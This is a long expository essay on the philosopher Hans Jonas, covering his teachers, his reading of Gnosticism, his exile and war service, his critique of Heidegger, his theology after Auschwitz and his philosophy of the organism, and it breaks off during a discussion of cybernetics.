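# Hans Jonas: from Heidegger's student to philosopher of technological responsibility

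## What did Jonas learn from Husserl, Heidegger and Bultmann, and what did he find in Gnosticism?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-Jewish philosopher whose best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), is about what people with the power of modern technology owe to those who will live after them. He was 76 when it came out, and it made him famous in West Germany. Rachel Salamander, in her foreword to Jonas's *Memoirs* (2008), recalls that in the 1980s hardly any church academy would plan a program without him. Specialists had known him since the 1930s for his interpretation of Gnosticism, a group of late-antique religious movements that, on his reading, taught that a lower power had made the world and that salvation came through secret knowledge (*gnosis* in Greek). Between these two projects, he developed a philosophy of the living organism. His wife, Lore Jonas, associated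 Gnosticism with the past, the organism with the present and responsibility with the future. Jonas left Germany in 1933, fought in the British army against Hitler, and taught in Jerusalem, Canada and finally New York. His books on Gnosticism grew directly out of his student years, above all out of what he learned from his teachers Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Rudolf Bultmann.

### Mönchengladbach, Freiburg, Berlin

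Jonas grew up in Mönchengladbach, in the Rhineland, where his father Gustav ran a linen mill with about sixty workers. His mother Rosa was the daughter of a well-known rabbi. Gustav chaired the local branch of the Centralverein, an association of German Jews who saw no conflict between being German and being Jewish. After the First World War, Jonas became a Zionist against his father's wishes. The biographical chapter of *Hans Jonas-Handbuch* (Bongardt, Burckhart et al., 2021) traces this to his reading of Martin Buber's addresses on Judaism and of the Hebrew prophets, whom he came to know through Protestant scholars of the history of religion. Jonas later said that he heard the word of God in the prophets, "but as a human word". He later treated Christian and Gnostic writings in much the same way, as human testimony that a philosopher can take seriously without sharing the faith behind it.

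Jonas wrote about exile before he wrote about Gnosticism. One of his first essays, from 1922, dealt with the idea of dispersion and regathering in the prophets. The connection between the two subjects is limited, because the exile of the prophets ends within history, when a people returns to its land, while the Gnostic is estranged from the world itself and no political movement could change that.

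In 1921 Jonas went to Freiburg to study with Husserl (1859–1938), the founder of phenomenology, a method of describing experience as it is lived, before any scientific theory about it. When someone listens to a melody, for example, a physicist can describe the sound waves and a physiologist the ear. Husserl sets this aside, along with the question of what exists outside the experience, and asks how the melody is present to the listener. The note that has just ended is still present in a way, or there would be no melody, and the listener already expects the next one. Careful description of this kind reveals a structure that any hearing of a melody must have.

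Jonas soon moved to Berlin, where he studied at the university and at the Hochschule für die Wissenschaft des Judentums, a liberal rabbinical seminary. There, at eighteen, he wrote a paper against Kant, who had treated space and time in parallel, as the two forms of human perception. Jonas objected that time has a stronger claim to reality than space, because time is the form in which the self is actual at all. He conceded that this was rather bold for a beginner. He was already thinking about time and the self some years before Heidegger made that connection famous.

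It is harder to say what Jonas kept from Husserl than what he kept from Heidegger and Bultmann. Salamander puts him on Heidegger's side of the revolt against Husserl, which is fair to his doctrines but less so to his method. Wiese (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Jonas, Hans*, describes the Gnosticism books as a phenomenological survey of motifs, symbols and attitudes, and notes that Jonas deliberately left out where the movements came from and how they developed in their social settings. That looks very like Husserl's procedure, applied to a religion instead of a melody.

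Sources disagree about when Jonas followed Heidegger to Marburg. Kurt Rudolph, a historian of Gnosticism, gives 1923 in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *JONAS, Hans*. Salamander gives 1924, and the biographical chapter in the handbook gives the winter semester of 1924/25. The better date is 1924, because Jonas was still in Freiburg in November 1923, attending his teacher Julius Ebbinghaus's Kant seminar. In a surviving manuscript from that month, he spent some twenty pages attacking Ebbinghaus over whether geometry contains analytic judgments (judgments true by virtue of their concepts alone). Heidegger had moved in 1923, which probably explains the confusion.

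### Heidegger and Bultmann in Marburg

Heidegger (1889–1976) was then writing *Being and Time* (1927). Jonas admired him enormously, though he later wrote with some distaste of the "cult community" of students around Heidegger. The book's existential analysis, a description of the basic structures of human existence, was the part that mattered for Jonas. According to Heidegger, we always find ourselves already in a world, using things and living with others, and never start as detached observers who then make contact with it. We did not choose to be in this world, a condition he calls thrownness. Our existence is always at stake for us, and it will end. Most of the time we avoid facing this by living and thinking as everyone else does. In moments of dread the familiar world loses its significance, and we notice that we are not at home in it.

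Heidegger meant these as structures of human existence in general, which made them attractive to a historian. If they apply to everyone, they apply to a villager in second-century Syria, and a historian can ask how the writer of an ancient text experienced being thrown into a world. Saskia Wendel, in her chapter on Marburg in the handbook by Bongardt and colleagues, identifies thrownness, mortality, care and the temporal character of existence as the ideas that stayed with Jonas.

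Bultmann (1884–1976), a Protestant scholar of the New Testament, gave Jonas a way to put such a question to religious texts. His method, demythologizing, treats myths as statements about human existence rather than reports about the cosmos. The New Testament describes a heaven above the earth, demons, and a Last Judgment soon to come. A modern reader cannot accept these as literal fact. Bultmann asked what understanding of life they express, rather than cutting them out as some liberal theologians had done. On this reading, the coming end of the world means that the hearer must decide now. Wendel points out that Bultmann had the outline of this program before he met Heidegger and then used Heidegger's analysis to develop it.

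Wendel thinks Jonas's work on Gnosticism probably influenced his teacher Bultmann's work in turn. Jonas wrote of "demythologized" consciousness in his 1930 book on Augustine, eleven years before Bultmann gave the 1941 lecture on New Testament and mythology that made the term famous. Luca Settimo devotes a chapter of *Hans Jonas The Early Years* (Herskowitz, Lapidot and Wiese, 2024) to Jonas's contribution to demythologizing.

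Jonas and his friend Hannah Arendt, the future political philosopher, were the only Jews in Bultmann's seminar, where Jonas gave a paper in 1925 on gnosis in the Gospel of John. The topic suited this Gospel, in which a redeemer comes down from above into a world that does not recognize him, light and darkness are constant themes, and eternal life consists in knowing God. Bultmann believed that a Gnostic myth of redemption lay behind the Gospel's account. To judge whether he was right, one had to know what the Gnostics themselves had meant by knowledge, and that question took Jonas well outside the New Testament. According to *»Der unbestechliche Geist der Wahrheit«*, the introduction to the published Bultmann–Jonas letters, this seminar led him to Gnosis research.

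Jonas took up Gnosticism at a good time, because new sources were coming into use. For centuries scholars had known the Gnostics mainly through the Church Fathers, who wrote to refute them. By the 1920s, expeditions to the Turfan oasis in Central Asia had brought back writings of the Manichaeans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, and scholars were translating the books of the Mandaeans, a baptizing community that still lives in Iraq and Iran.

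The paper grew into a dissertation, *Der Begriff der Gnosis* ("The Concept of Gnosis"). Heidegger was the first examiner, but Wendel credits Bultmann with actually supervising it. Jonas passed his oral examination on February 29, 1928. Arendt wrote her dissertation on the concept of love in Augustine, and Jonas later remarked that his own topic was potentially "a thousand times more political". The remark has some merit, since people who regard the whole world as a prison are unlikely to respect its rulers. But the comparison is ungenerous, and Wendel criticizes Jonas for saying so little about Arendt as a thinker.

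Augustine was also the subject of Jonas's first book, *Augustin und das paulinische Freiheitsproblem* (1930). It starts from Romans 7, where Paul complains that he does not do the good he wants to do. Jonas reads this as describing what happens to a free will when it tries to be good and watches itself trying. Augustine turned the same experience into a doctrine of inherited sin and grace while arguing against the Pelagians, who held that people can keep God's commandments by their own effort. He thus treated an inner conflict as a fact about the human species. Wiese sees this book as the basis of Jonas's later view that freedom is the defining feature of human existence.

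Jonas's dissertation was one chapter of a larger work on Gnosticism, *Gnosis und spätantiker Geist* ("Gnosis and the Spirit of Late Antiquity"). He finished the first volume in 1933 and left Germany that September. It was published in Göttingen in 1934 with a preface by Bultmann, who thus publicly vouched for a Jewish émigré a year after Hitler took power. Half of the second volume appeared in 1954 and the rest in 1993. Most English readers know the theory from *The Gnostic Religion* (1958), a revised version of the German study.

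### One attitude behind the myths

The Gnostic sources combine Iranian powers of light and darkness, Babylonian planets, characters from Genesis, Greek philosophical terms and, often, Christ. Earlier scholars had mostly tried to trace each element to its origin, and the more they succeeded, the more Gnosticism looked like a collection of borrowings. Jonas supposed instead that a particular attitude to existence came first, and that the Gnostics gave new meaning to whatever myths were available in order to express that attitude as a story about gods and worlds.

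Part of this came from Oswald Spengler, who had borrowed the word "pseudomorphosis" from mineralogy in *The Decline of the West*. In mineralogy, it describes a crystal that fills the hollow left by another crystal and so takes on a shape that is not its own. Jonas thought that a new religious spirit from the East had filled the forms of Greek thought in the same way. His best illustration is the word *cosmos*. For the Greek philosophers, it meant a beautiful, rational order in which human beings had their place. The Gnostics agreed that the heavens were orderly, but they saw that order as the discipline of a jail. Jonas also noticed that they had no doctrine of virtue in the strict sense. He connected this to their view of the cosmos, because someone who sees no value in the things of this world has little reason to value what people do in it.

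The method can be applied to the *Hymn of the Pearl*, a poem preserved in the *Acts of Thomas*, a third-century Christian legend. The narrator is a king's son. His parents take off his splendid robe and send him from the East down to Egypt to fetch a pearl that a serpent guards. Alone and a stranger there, he puts on Egyptian clothes to avoid attention, but the Egyptians find him out and give him their food. He forgets who he is, serves their king and falls into a deep sleep. When his parents learn of this, they write him a letter, which flies to him like an eagle and becomes speech. He wakes and finds that the letter matches what was already written in his heart. He charms the serpent by naming his father, takes the pearl, throws off the dirty clothes and goes home. The robe comes to meet him, and he sees himself in it as in a mirror.

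In the poem, Egypt stands for the material world, the serpent for the power that rules it, and the foreign clothes for the body. Jonas makes more of his argument in an earlier chapter of *The Gnostic Religion*, where he collects images from across Gnostic literature: the alien, the fall and capture, dread and homesickness, numbness and sleep, the noise of the world, and the call from without. Nearly all of them appear in the poem, and Jonas shows that they are connected. A stranger in a foreign country is at first lonely and afraid. If he learns its ways too well, he stops being afraid, but this is worse because he has forgotten that he comes from somewhere else. Sleep represents that forgetting, and since the sleeper cannot wake himself, the call has to come from outside. On this view, homesickness is a good sign because it means he has begun to remember.

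The poem has several parallels with *Being and Time*. Wiese lists the loss of self, abandonment in the world and the fundamental role of fear among the categories Jonas took from Heidegger. The prince finds himself in a place that is not his own. He eats with the Egyptians and lives as they do, and Heidegger thinks most of us likewise spend our days living as others do. Heidegger describes conscience as a call from a person's own self that conveys no information and only summons him back to that self from what everyone does. The prince's letter is similar, because it contains only what was already in his heart.

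The fit proves less than it may first seem to, because a reader who already has the concept of thrownness will easily find it in a poem about a boy far from home. The prince has not really been thrown, since his parents sent him on an errand, promised him a reward, and keep watch over him throughout. He also has a palace to return to, whereas Heidegger's human being has nothing like it. This difference became important to Jonas when he later compared Gnosticism with modern nihilism. The poem also contains no creator, although the idea that a lower power made the world is central to Jonas's account of Gnosticism.

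Jonas answered that last point by dividing the Gnostic systems into types, of which two matter most. In the Syrian-Egyptian type, darkness arises through a disaster within the godhead. The Iranian type, with Mani as its great representative, begins with light and darkness as two independent powers, so the origin of darkness needs no explanation. Encyclopaedia Iranica reports that he placed the *Hymn* at an early stage of the Iranian type. This accounts for why the *Hymn* doesn't explain where Egypt and its serpent came from. But it also means that Gnosticism has to include systems with different accounts of the origin of evil, and one may wonder what unites them apart from the mood Jonas detected in all of them.

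### Was there one Gnosticism?

Michael Williams developed that doubt in *Rethinking "Gnosticism"* (1996), which proposes abandoning the category. He argues that the texts grouped under this label disagree on the features supposed to define it, such as how bad the creator is, what the body is worth and how one ought to live. On his view, a single Gnostic religion is a misleading type constructed by scholars. Michael Waldstein directed the charge at Jonas in a 2000 article whose title includes the phrase "Hans Jonas' Construct 'Gnosticism'". Jonas could have replied that he was looking for the attitude beneath the doctrines and never expected the doctrines to agree. But if no difference between two texts can count against a common attitude, it is unclear what evidence could show that Jonas was wrong.

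The doubts owed a good deal to new evidence. In 1945 farmers near Nag Hammadi in Upper Egypt found a jar of Coptic books, giving scholars a large collection of writings from inside these movements. With these texts, Wiese explains, historians could distinguish the various currents far more precisely than Jonas could, and most publications since the 1980s refer to him only in passing. Jonas added a chapter on the discoveries to *The Gnostic Religion* and worked new material into later editions, but left his basic conception as it was.

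The new texts also supported one of Jonas's arguments. In 1954 he had argued that Gnostic mysticism grew out of Gnostic mythology. He thought the story of a soul rising through the heavens came first, and that people later tried to make that ascent inwardly, in ecstasy. The historian of religion Podemann Sørensen thinks the *Letter of Eugnostos*, one of the Nag Hammadi writings, supports this and is far better evidence than anything Jonas had at the time.

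Scholars also disagree about what Jonas's theory was. They usually read him as an existentialist who thought the Gnostics had discovered their own alienation and freedom by personal choice. Sariel (2023), in *Jonasian Gnosticism*, rejects this reading as a scholarly habit with little basis in what Jonas wrote. He argues that Jonas was describing a worldview that took an extreme form in Gnosticism and a moderate one in Christianity. This correction seems useful, and the title of the German work, with its phrase "spirit of late antiquity", supports it. But it does little to answer Williams, because a theory that treats Gnosticism as the extreme form of a larger worldview still requires Gnosticism to be one thing.

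Today's specialists are polite about Jonas but don't rely on him. Bongardt (2015), in *Der "ganze" Jonas*, reports that they regard his existential approach as a not unimportant stage in the history of their subject. Wiese is warmer, with reason, because Jonas took the study of Gnosticism away from church historians, who had treated it as a heresy, and a generation of researchers began from his interpretation. Rudolph still values his reconstruction of Mani's system from scattered reports, most of them by Mani's opponents.

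Recent scholars ask what Jonas was trying to do by writing about the Gnostics more often than whether he was right about them. Herskowitz and colleagues collected chapters on his debts to his teachers, the neglected second volume, the years in Jerusalem between the German work and the English one, and the motif of uprootedness in his early writings. One chapter, Engel's *The Gnostic Myth as a Gambit in German Intellectual Tradition*, treats the 1934 book as a contribution to a German argument about dualism dating from the nineteenth century, rather than to the study of late antiquity.

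## How did exile, war and the break with Heidegger change his philosophy?

Jonas left Germany in 1933, vowing to return only as a soldier in a victorious army. He did so twelve years later. For much of his time away he did little work on Gnosticism, and instead began to think about living things. When he took up Gnosticism again in the 1950s, he used it to criticize Heidegger, whose ideas had helped him understand it.

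### London, Jerusalem and the appeal of 1939

Jonas went first to London. The encyclopedia entry *Jonas, Hans* places him in Jerusalem by the time his book on Gnosticism appeared in 1934, but the University of Vienna's short chronology, *Hans Jonas*, and the German philosophy magazine der blaue reiter both date his arrival to 1935. The later date fits a story that Wiese, in *The Life and Thought of Hans Jonas* (2007), takes from the memoirs. One autumn day, which Jonas thought must have been in 1934, he was walking in Hyde Park with the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who suddenly said, "I feel awful." Jonas felt the same. It was Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, and neither of them was in synagogue. Jonas thought the episode revealed more about Strauss, who had torn himself away from an Orthodox home, than about himself, because his own parents had already given up the old beliefs.

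In Jerusalem he joined the Haganah, the underground Jewish militia, and taught at the Hebrew University, where writing lectures in Hebrew took him a long time. He was happier in a weekly circle of German-speaking scholars that included Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism. Its members competed to write in the style of famous German authors.

Jonas was relieved when Britain declared war in September 1939. He wrote an appeal, "Our Part in This War: A Word to Jewish Men". Its main argument contrasts the Jews with Hitler's other enemies. Britain and France had particular interests at stake and could at least imagine a compromise with Germany, having tried for years to reach one. The Jews could not compromise, because the Nazis rejected them as a category of human beings, whatever they did or believed. Jonas called the Jews the Nazis' "metaphysical enemy". Germany had been making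 war on them since 1933, and they could now fight back for the first time.

Jonas therefore argued that Jews should fight as Jews, under their own flag, on the western front. They should ask for no political reward, since they would be defending themselves and not doing anyone a favor. Nor should they think of Palestine as a refuge, because no Jewish settlement there could survive a German victory. He also called the war, figuratively, the first religious war of modern times, fought between a cult of power and a humanism that had inherited its respect for conscience and the individual from Israel, even where its adherents no longer believed in God. The appeal contains the word "extermination", but Jonas later said that he had not yet thought of violent extermination when he wrote it.

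Few people read it, partly because it was in German. The British commander's office was polite and promised nothing. The Jewish Agency, which represented the Jews of Palestine to the British, disliked private initiatives in such matters, and the French consul could only suggest the Foreign Legion. Jonas's friend George Lichtheim compared him to Parsifal, the "dumb fool". When the British began taking volunteers, Jonas was the only one of his group to come forward.

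### A gunner's letters

At thirty-seven Jonas was too old for the infantry, so in 1940 he joined the First Palestine Anti-Aircraft Battery, which defended the oil refineries at Haifa and later served on Cyprus. He had asked for a Jewish force in 1939, but the Jewish Brigade was formed only in September 1944, when Churchill overruled his generals and brought the scattered Jewish units together. Salamander therefore cannot be right that Jonas fought in the Brigade for five years. He landed with it at Taranto as a master gunner and fought in one larger battle, on the river Senio in 1945, where the Brigade broke through the German lines shortly before the German forces in Italy surrendered.

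Jonas had heard of the deportations and the camps, but learned about the gas chambers only as he moved north through Italy. He also heard stories of rescue. Two sisters in hiding in Udine told him about a woman who had sold them lard on the black market at an outrageous price. When she found out who they were, she came to their door after dark and gave the money back.

Throughout these years Jonas wrote to Lore, whom he had married in 1943. Besides love letters, he sent her what he called "didactic letters", in which he asked what the existence of organisms implies about being in general, and what their nature can tell us about consciousness, emotion and mind. He said he took up this new subject because, as a soldier, he had no library for research on Gnosticism. That left him with the question of what our existence means, which he thought every philosopher should be asking anyway. Lore thought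 that the constant danger of death had led him to think about life.

Neither explanation is quite complete. Jonas lacked the library of a historian of religion, but he did have some books, because Lore sent him whatever she could find in Palestine by scientists such as Darwin and John Haldane. His one large battle, at the Senio, cannot have prompted the inquiry, because one of the letters dates from January 3, 1944, eight months before the Brigade existed and more than a year before the battle.

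In one of the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, Jonas answers an objection from his wife. He had claimed that the world needs human beings to reflect it and that it gains a new existence through this reflection. Lore replied that human beings make this demand themselves and then believe they received it from the world. Jonas agreed that she had correctly described the human side of the matter, but refused to treat her description as an alternative to his own claim. Her objection is a good one, and it applies to much of what he wrote afterwards, because anyone who finds purpose in nature has to show that they did not put it there.

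### Germany in 1945

Jonas returned to Mönchengladbach in British uniform and learned that the Nazis had deported his mother to Łódź and murdered her in Auschwitz. His father had died in 1938. In "Vows", a poem he wrote for Lore in 1988, he admits that he exulted at the sight of the ruined German cities, but says the victory tasted bitter because he had been unable to save anyone.

Jonas went to see the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had stayed in Heidelberg throughout the war with his Jewish wife. The couple had always kept poison within reach. Jaspers greeted him with "It is our fault that we are still alive!" Jonas also visited Bultmann in Marburg and his publisher in Göttingen, who told him to finish the second volume on Gnosticism. He would not visit Heidegger, who had become rector of the University of Freiburg in 1933 and had publicly supported Hitler. According to Salamander, Jonas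 considered Heidegger's conduct a "catastrophe for philosophy" as well as a personal failing. He had believed that devotion to truth ennobles the soul, but it had not protected one of the greatest philosophers of the age.

In 1948 Israel called Jonas up for its War of Independence. He served into 1949 and was tired of war by then. The Hebrew University's two chairs of philosophy were taken, and he still found it hard to express his ideas in Hebrew. In 1949 he accepted a visiting professorship at McGill University in Montreal.

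### The case against Heidegger

Jonas first set out his philosophical objections to Heidegger in 1952, in "Gnosticism and Modern Nihilism", which the Jonas scholar Roberto Franzini Tibaldeo counts among his most famous essays. Nihilism is the view that the world contains no value or purpose that could guide human action. Jonas had earlier interpreted the Gnostics using Heidegger's concepts, and in this essay he reversed the method, using Gnostic thought to interpret Heidegger.

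Jonas noticed that the Gnostics, like Heidegger, spoke of human beings as "thrown" into the world. The Gnostics felt no kinship with nature and recognized no moral law in it. Jonas compared this to Nietzsche's announcement that God is dead, after which human beings must create their own values. A Gnostic formula also describes where the believer came from and where he is going but leaves out the present. Jonas thought *Being and Time* had the same gap. Heidegger has a rich vocabulary for the past, into which we have been thrown, and for the future, toward which we project ourselves, but he treats the present as little more than a moment of crisis between the two. Jonas explained the gap by arguing that we look at things for their own sake in the present, and a world without value has nothing worth looking at in this way.

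The essay also describes a difference that Jonas considered more important than any of the parallels. The Gnostic's world is hostile, while the nature described by modern science is indifferent. A hostile world is dreadful, but it still takes an interest in people, and they know what they need to escape. Indifferent nature can't teach anyone how to live, even by opposing it. Pascal had already felt this in the seventeenth century, when he wrote of his fear of infinite spaces that did not know him, but he still believed in God. Heidegger kept the idea that we have been thrown into the world without keeping anyone who could have thrown us, and Jonas doubted that the idea made sense that way.

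The doubt about Jonas's reading of the *Hymn of the Pearl* applies here too, because he had described the Gnostics in Heidegger's vocabulary from the start. This makes the parallels considerably less convincing. The difference is much less affected, because his method would have tended to hide it.

Scholars disagree about what the essay shows. According to *Jonas, Hans*, Jonas saw modern nihilism as a secular return to Gnostic thinking. Daniel Herskowitz, in *Reading Heidegger against the Grain* (2021), rejects this reading and argues that Jonas saw existentialism as a reaction to seventeenth-century science, which had destroyed the conceptual world in which Gnosticism was possible. This makes the criticism more pointed, because Heidegger had accused others of reducing nature to something measurable and usable, and Jonas was claiming that Heidegger's own philosophy was a product of that reduction.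 Herskowitz seems to be right, given the importance Jonas attached to the difference between a hostile world and an indifferent one. Jonathan Cahana, in *A Gnostic Critic of Modernity* (2018), goes further and argues that Jonas never tried to overcome Gnosticism and used it throughout as a source of ideas for healing modernity.

After criticising the early Heidegger, Jonas turned to the later work in a 1964 lecture at Drew University in New Jersey, "Heidegger and Theology". His audience included Protestant theologians who hoped that Heidegger's later thinking could help them speak about God. Jonas now made almost the opposite charge, that Heidegger's world was full of gods and fate rather than empty. In it, Being reveals itself in history and calls on human beings to respond. Jonas told the theologians that this was paganism. The God of the Bible stands above the world and judges what happens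 in it, whereas Heidegger's Being is whatever reveals itself. Hitler's rise had also come as a call of destiny, and Heidegger had answered it. Jonas argued that nothing in Heidegger's thought, in 1933 or since, would let a person tell which calls to refuse.

Bultmann used the same analysis of existence as Heidegger but, as his preface to Jonas's book shows, behaved quite differently, which suggests that Heidegger's philosophy committed nobody to Hitler. Bultmann, however, was a Christian and could take his standards from outside that philosophy, which is close to what Jonas was saying. The lecture gives a good reason to think that Heidegger's philosophy could not have stopped him from supporting Hitler, but a weaker reason to think that it led him to do so.

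Heidegger's defenders answered quickly. A note in the Portuguese translation, *Heidegger e a Teologia* (Jonas, 2016), records that a scholar who had written a major book on Heidegger replied at Fordham University on April 27, weeks after the lecture. Scott (1966) published another reply in *Heidegger Reconsidered*. When Jonas and Heidegger met long after the war, Jonas hoped for some word of apology. None came, and he left after twenty minutes.

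### One of Heidegger's children?

Richard Wolin, an American intellectual historian, doubts that Jonas moved so far from Heidegger's philosophy. In *Heidegger's Children* (2001), he groups Jonas with Arendt, Karl Löwith and Herbert Marcuse, Jewish students who turned against Heidegger but, in Wolin's view, kept more of his thinking than they realized.

The philosopher Lawrence Vogel, whom Herskowitz quotes, describes the central argument of Jonas's philosophy of the organism as "extending his teacher's categories to nature as a whole". Heidegger had said only of human beings that their existence is at stake for them. Jonas says this of every living thing, since anything alive must keep itself going or die. He still drew on *Being and Time* after 1964. *The «great burden» of religion* examines an unpublished 1967 lecture on the book, in which Jonas adopted Heidegger's idea that existence is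 a burden and connected it with responsibility toward other people, God and the world.

But extending Heidegger's concepts to all organisms changes his doctrine. If even a simple organism has something at stake, then human beings are not the only creatures that care about anything, and nature is not indifferent in the way that *Being and Time* seems to require. Jonas also complained that Heidegger wrote at length about care but hardly mentioned the body, although hunger is the most obvious reason a creature has to care about anything. Wolin is right that the concepts come from Heidegger, but Jonas used them to argue for a conclusion that Heidegger's early philosophy excludes. He had begun asking about organisms in 1944, eight years before he published his criticism.

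### A God without power

Jonas's concern with value in the world also led him back to the question of God. In a 1961 lecture at Harvard he told a myth he had invented, which he later developed into "The Concept of God after Auschwitz". The online reader *Hans Jonas*, from Darwin's Jews, reprints the English version of 1968. The better-known German version dates from 1984, when the University of Tübingen gave Jonas a prize named after Leopold Lucas, a rabbi who had died in Theresienstadt. Lucas's wife, like Jonas's mother, had died in Auschwitz.

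In the myth, God gives himself up entirely so that there can be a world, and keeps no power to direct it. For ages there is only matter. Then life appears, bringing feeling and striving, and from these God begins to recover a content of his own. As long as there are only plants and animals, nothing can go wrong for him, because every creature enriches him just by living. Human beings bring knowledge and freedom, and from then on his fate depends on what they do. This God suffers and changes with the world. He cares about his creatures but has left it to others to act on that care.

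The first of Jonas's two arguments against omnipotence is logical. Power is always power over something, and whatever exists offers some resistance. A being with all the power would have nothing to exercise it on, so absolute power amounts to no power. This argument is too quick, because a God who could abolish or alter everything else at will would be omnipotent in any sense that matters to a believer, even if other things existed. Jonas himself concedes that, as far as this argument goes, God's restraint might be voluntary and God could end it.

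Jonas's second argument against God's omnipotence is that, given the evil in the world, God cannot be good, all-powerful and intelligible to us at the same time. Goodness belongs to the idea of God, and Jonas thinks Judaism cannot accept a wholly unintelligible God because it holds that God has made his will known. He therefore gives up omnipotence. He rejects the alternative of a second, evil power, an idea he knew well from the Manichaeans, and appeals to *tzimtzum*, the teaching of Jewish mystics that God contracted himself to make room for the world. Other Jewish thinkers were less radical. The Orthodox theologian Eliezer Berkovits held that God restrains his power for the sake of human freedom, whereas Jonas said that God did not intervene at Auschwitz because he could not. For Jonas, the only miracles there came from the mostly unknown people who risked or gave their lives to help.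 He had heard about some such people in Italy.

The myth protects God's goodness less well than Jonas hoped. A God who risks everything on an experiment also risks the lives of those inside it, and Jonas writes that the suffering of animals "deepens the fullness of the symphony". He was more careful about the murdered children. He refused to accept that eternity had no place for them, but said only that he liked to believe it did.

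### Philosopher and Jew

Wiese thinks that scholars have underrated the Jewish side of Jonas's philosophy. Wolin had called Jonas a "non-Jewish Jew", and Wiese revises this to a "profoundly Jewish non-Jewish Jew". He argues that exile, the war and the Holocaust shaped Jonas's questions, and that the biblical idea of creation runs through Jonas's work from his criticism of Gnosticism to his ethics. Wiese's best evidence comes from talks to Jewish audiences, where Jonas used religious language that he did not use when writing for other philosophers. In 1967 Jonas told a synagogue congregation in Mount Vernon, New York, that God's voice speaks through tradition and that God and human beings had made a covenant.

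Jonas described himself as "philosopher and Jew at one and the same time" and said that the two were in tension. He held that a philosopher's method must be atheistic, meaning that faith may not settle any question in advance, and he did not want readers to take a universal argument for a Jewish one. His statements about his own faith are hard to reconcile. He told his friend Ernst Simon in a letter that he was a believer, but said in his memoirs that he did not believe in a personal God, though the Bible had moved him.

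In his essay on Jewish and Christian elements in philosophy, Jonas argues that an idea can enter philosophy from religion and then lose its connection with revelation, after which it has to stand on its own merits. Wiese can therefore be right about where Jonas's ideas came from even if Jonas is right that we should judge them without appeal to revelation. The Mount Vernon talk is evidence of what Jonas believed, or at least what he was willing to say in a synagogue, but it cannot show that his arguments need God as a premise.

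Simon asked why Jonas used phrases such as "image of God" in an ethics meant to do without religion. Jonas replied that the phrase was "symbolic shorthand" for something that philosophy could keep after faith had gone, and admitted that critics might accuse him of wanting the best of both worlds. His defense works only if he can explain what the shorthand stands for without mentioning God.

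## How did he get from the living organism to the ethics of technology?

Jonas did not want people to judge his philosophy by his books on Gnosticism. VoegelinView's *The Coherence of Biography and Philosophy* quotes his memoirs, in which he calls that work a "journeyman's project" and says that any discussion of his thought should start with his philosophical biology, his account of what it is to be an organism. He set out that account in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), which he considered his most important book. It contains almost no practical ethics. Yet two years later he was advising doctors on whom they might experiment on, and by 1972 he was arguing that all earlier ethics was inadequate for modern technology.

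### Montreal, Ottawa, New York

After a year at McGill, Jonas taught at Carleton University in Ottawa until 1955. He then moved to the New School for Social Research in New York, which had taken in refugee scholars since 1933. He chaired its philosophy department from 1957 to 1963 and was Alvin Johnson Professor from 1966 until he retired in 1976, according to The New School's *Hans Jonas’ Critical Edition of Philosophy Published*.

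His colleague Alfred Schütz applied Husserl's phenomenology to social life. Jonas had sided with Heidegger in the 1920s, and in Manhattan the two continued the old German argument over Husserl and Heidegger. Hannah Arendt, who also later taught at the New School, became a close friend again in the 1950s. They broke in 1963 over *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book on the trial of the Nazi official who had organized the deportations, and reconciled only after several years, when Lore Jonas intervened. Jonas also spent much of his time with scientists. His neighbors in New Rochelle included a group of mathematicians from Göttingen, and Lore thought this company had deepened his knowledge of the sciences.

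### A form that keeps changing its matter

The central idea of *The Phenomenon of Life* goes back to Jonas's wartime letters. Its most important chapter, "Is God a Mathematician?", dates from his first years in Canada at the latest, since Franzini Tibaldeo lists letters from 1950 and 1951 in which Jonas discussed its publication with a journal's editors.

Jonas begins the book with a reversal in the history of thought. Early peoples took life to be the normal state of things, and death puzzled them. Descartes later divided the world into minds, which think, and matter, which only takes up space. Lifeless matter then seemed normal, and it was life that needed explaining. Jonas thinks the division leaves no room for a living body, which takes up space and also feels.

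The chapter title comes from the physicist James Jeans's remark that the architect of the universe seemed to be a pure mathematician. Jonas asks what such a God would see in a living thing. This God would follow every particle exactly as it entered a certain region, moved in a complicated pattern and left again. A dog would be something like a wave crossing a lake, a shape that different water takes on in turn. Jonas concludes that the mathematician would have missed the dog, because nothing in the calculation would require him to say that the same dog had been there all along.

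Jonas's description starts from metabolism. A stone remains the same stone by keeping its matter, but a dog constantly breaks down and replaces the material of its body, and what lasts is the way that material is organized. In this sense a living thing is free of any particular matter, but it must keep taking in more or it dies. Jonas called this "needful freedom", because the same process creates both the freedom and the need. An organism therefore has to keep itself in existence at every moment, and it can fail. Jonas infers that it has a stake in what happens to it, and that this is already a first, very dim form of selfhood.

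Jonas argued that an organism differs from an engine, though both take in material and give off waste. Fuel passes through an engine and leaves its parts as they were, whereas an organism turns food into its own parts and expels the old material. An owner can also switch off an engine for the winter and start it again in spring, but an organism has to keep going to exist at all.

The second half of this contrast needs a qualification. A dried tardigrade, a microscopic animal that lives in moss, can go for years with no measurable metabolism and revive when wet again. Jonas would have to say that its life is suspended, which makes it more like the car. The first half still holds, because the animal has built and rebuilt its own body.

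He then traces how this freedom grows from plants to animals to human beings. A plant's roots touch what they absorb, but an animal usually has to perceive its food at a distance, move toward it and keep wanting it in the meantime, so perception, movement and emotion belong together. Each gain brings a new risk, since a creature that can hunt can also go hungry and be afraid. Human beings can also make images, which lets them consider how things might be. *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* quotes one of the wartime letters, in which Jonas had already named freedom as the "guiding concept" for interpreting life, and the German edition of 1973 is titled *Organismus und Freiheit* ("Organism and Freedom").

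### The torpedo and the cat

In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a founding paper of what Wiener later named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific term. They defined behavior as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a final state in which the thing behaving has a definite relation to another object. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. It uses feedback, continually measuring how far off course it is and correcting the error. They thought a cat chasing a mouse differed from the torpedo only because it could aim at where the mouse would be next.

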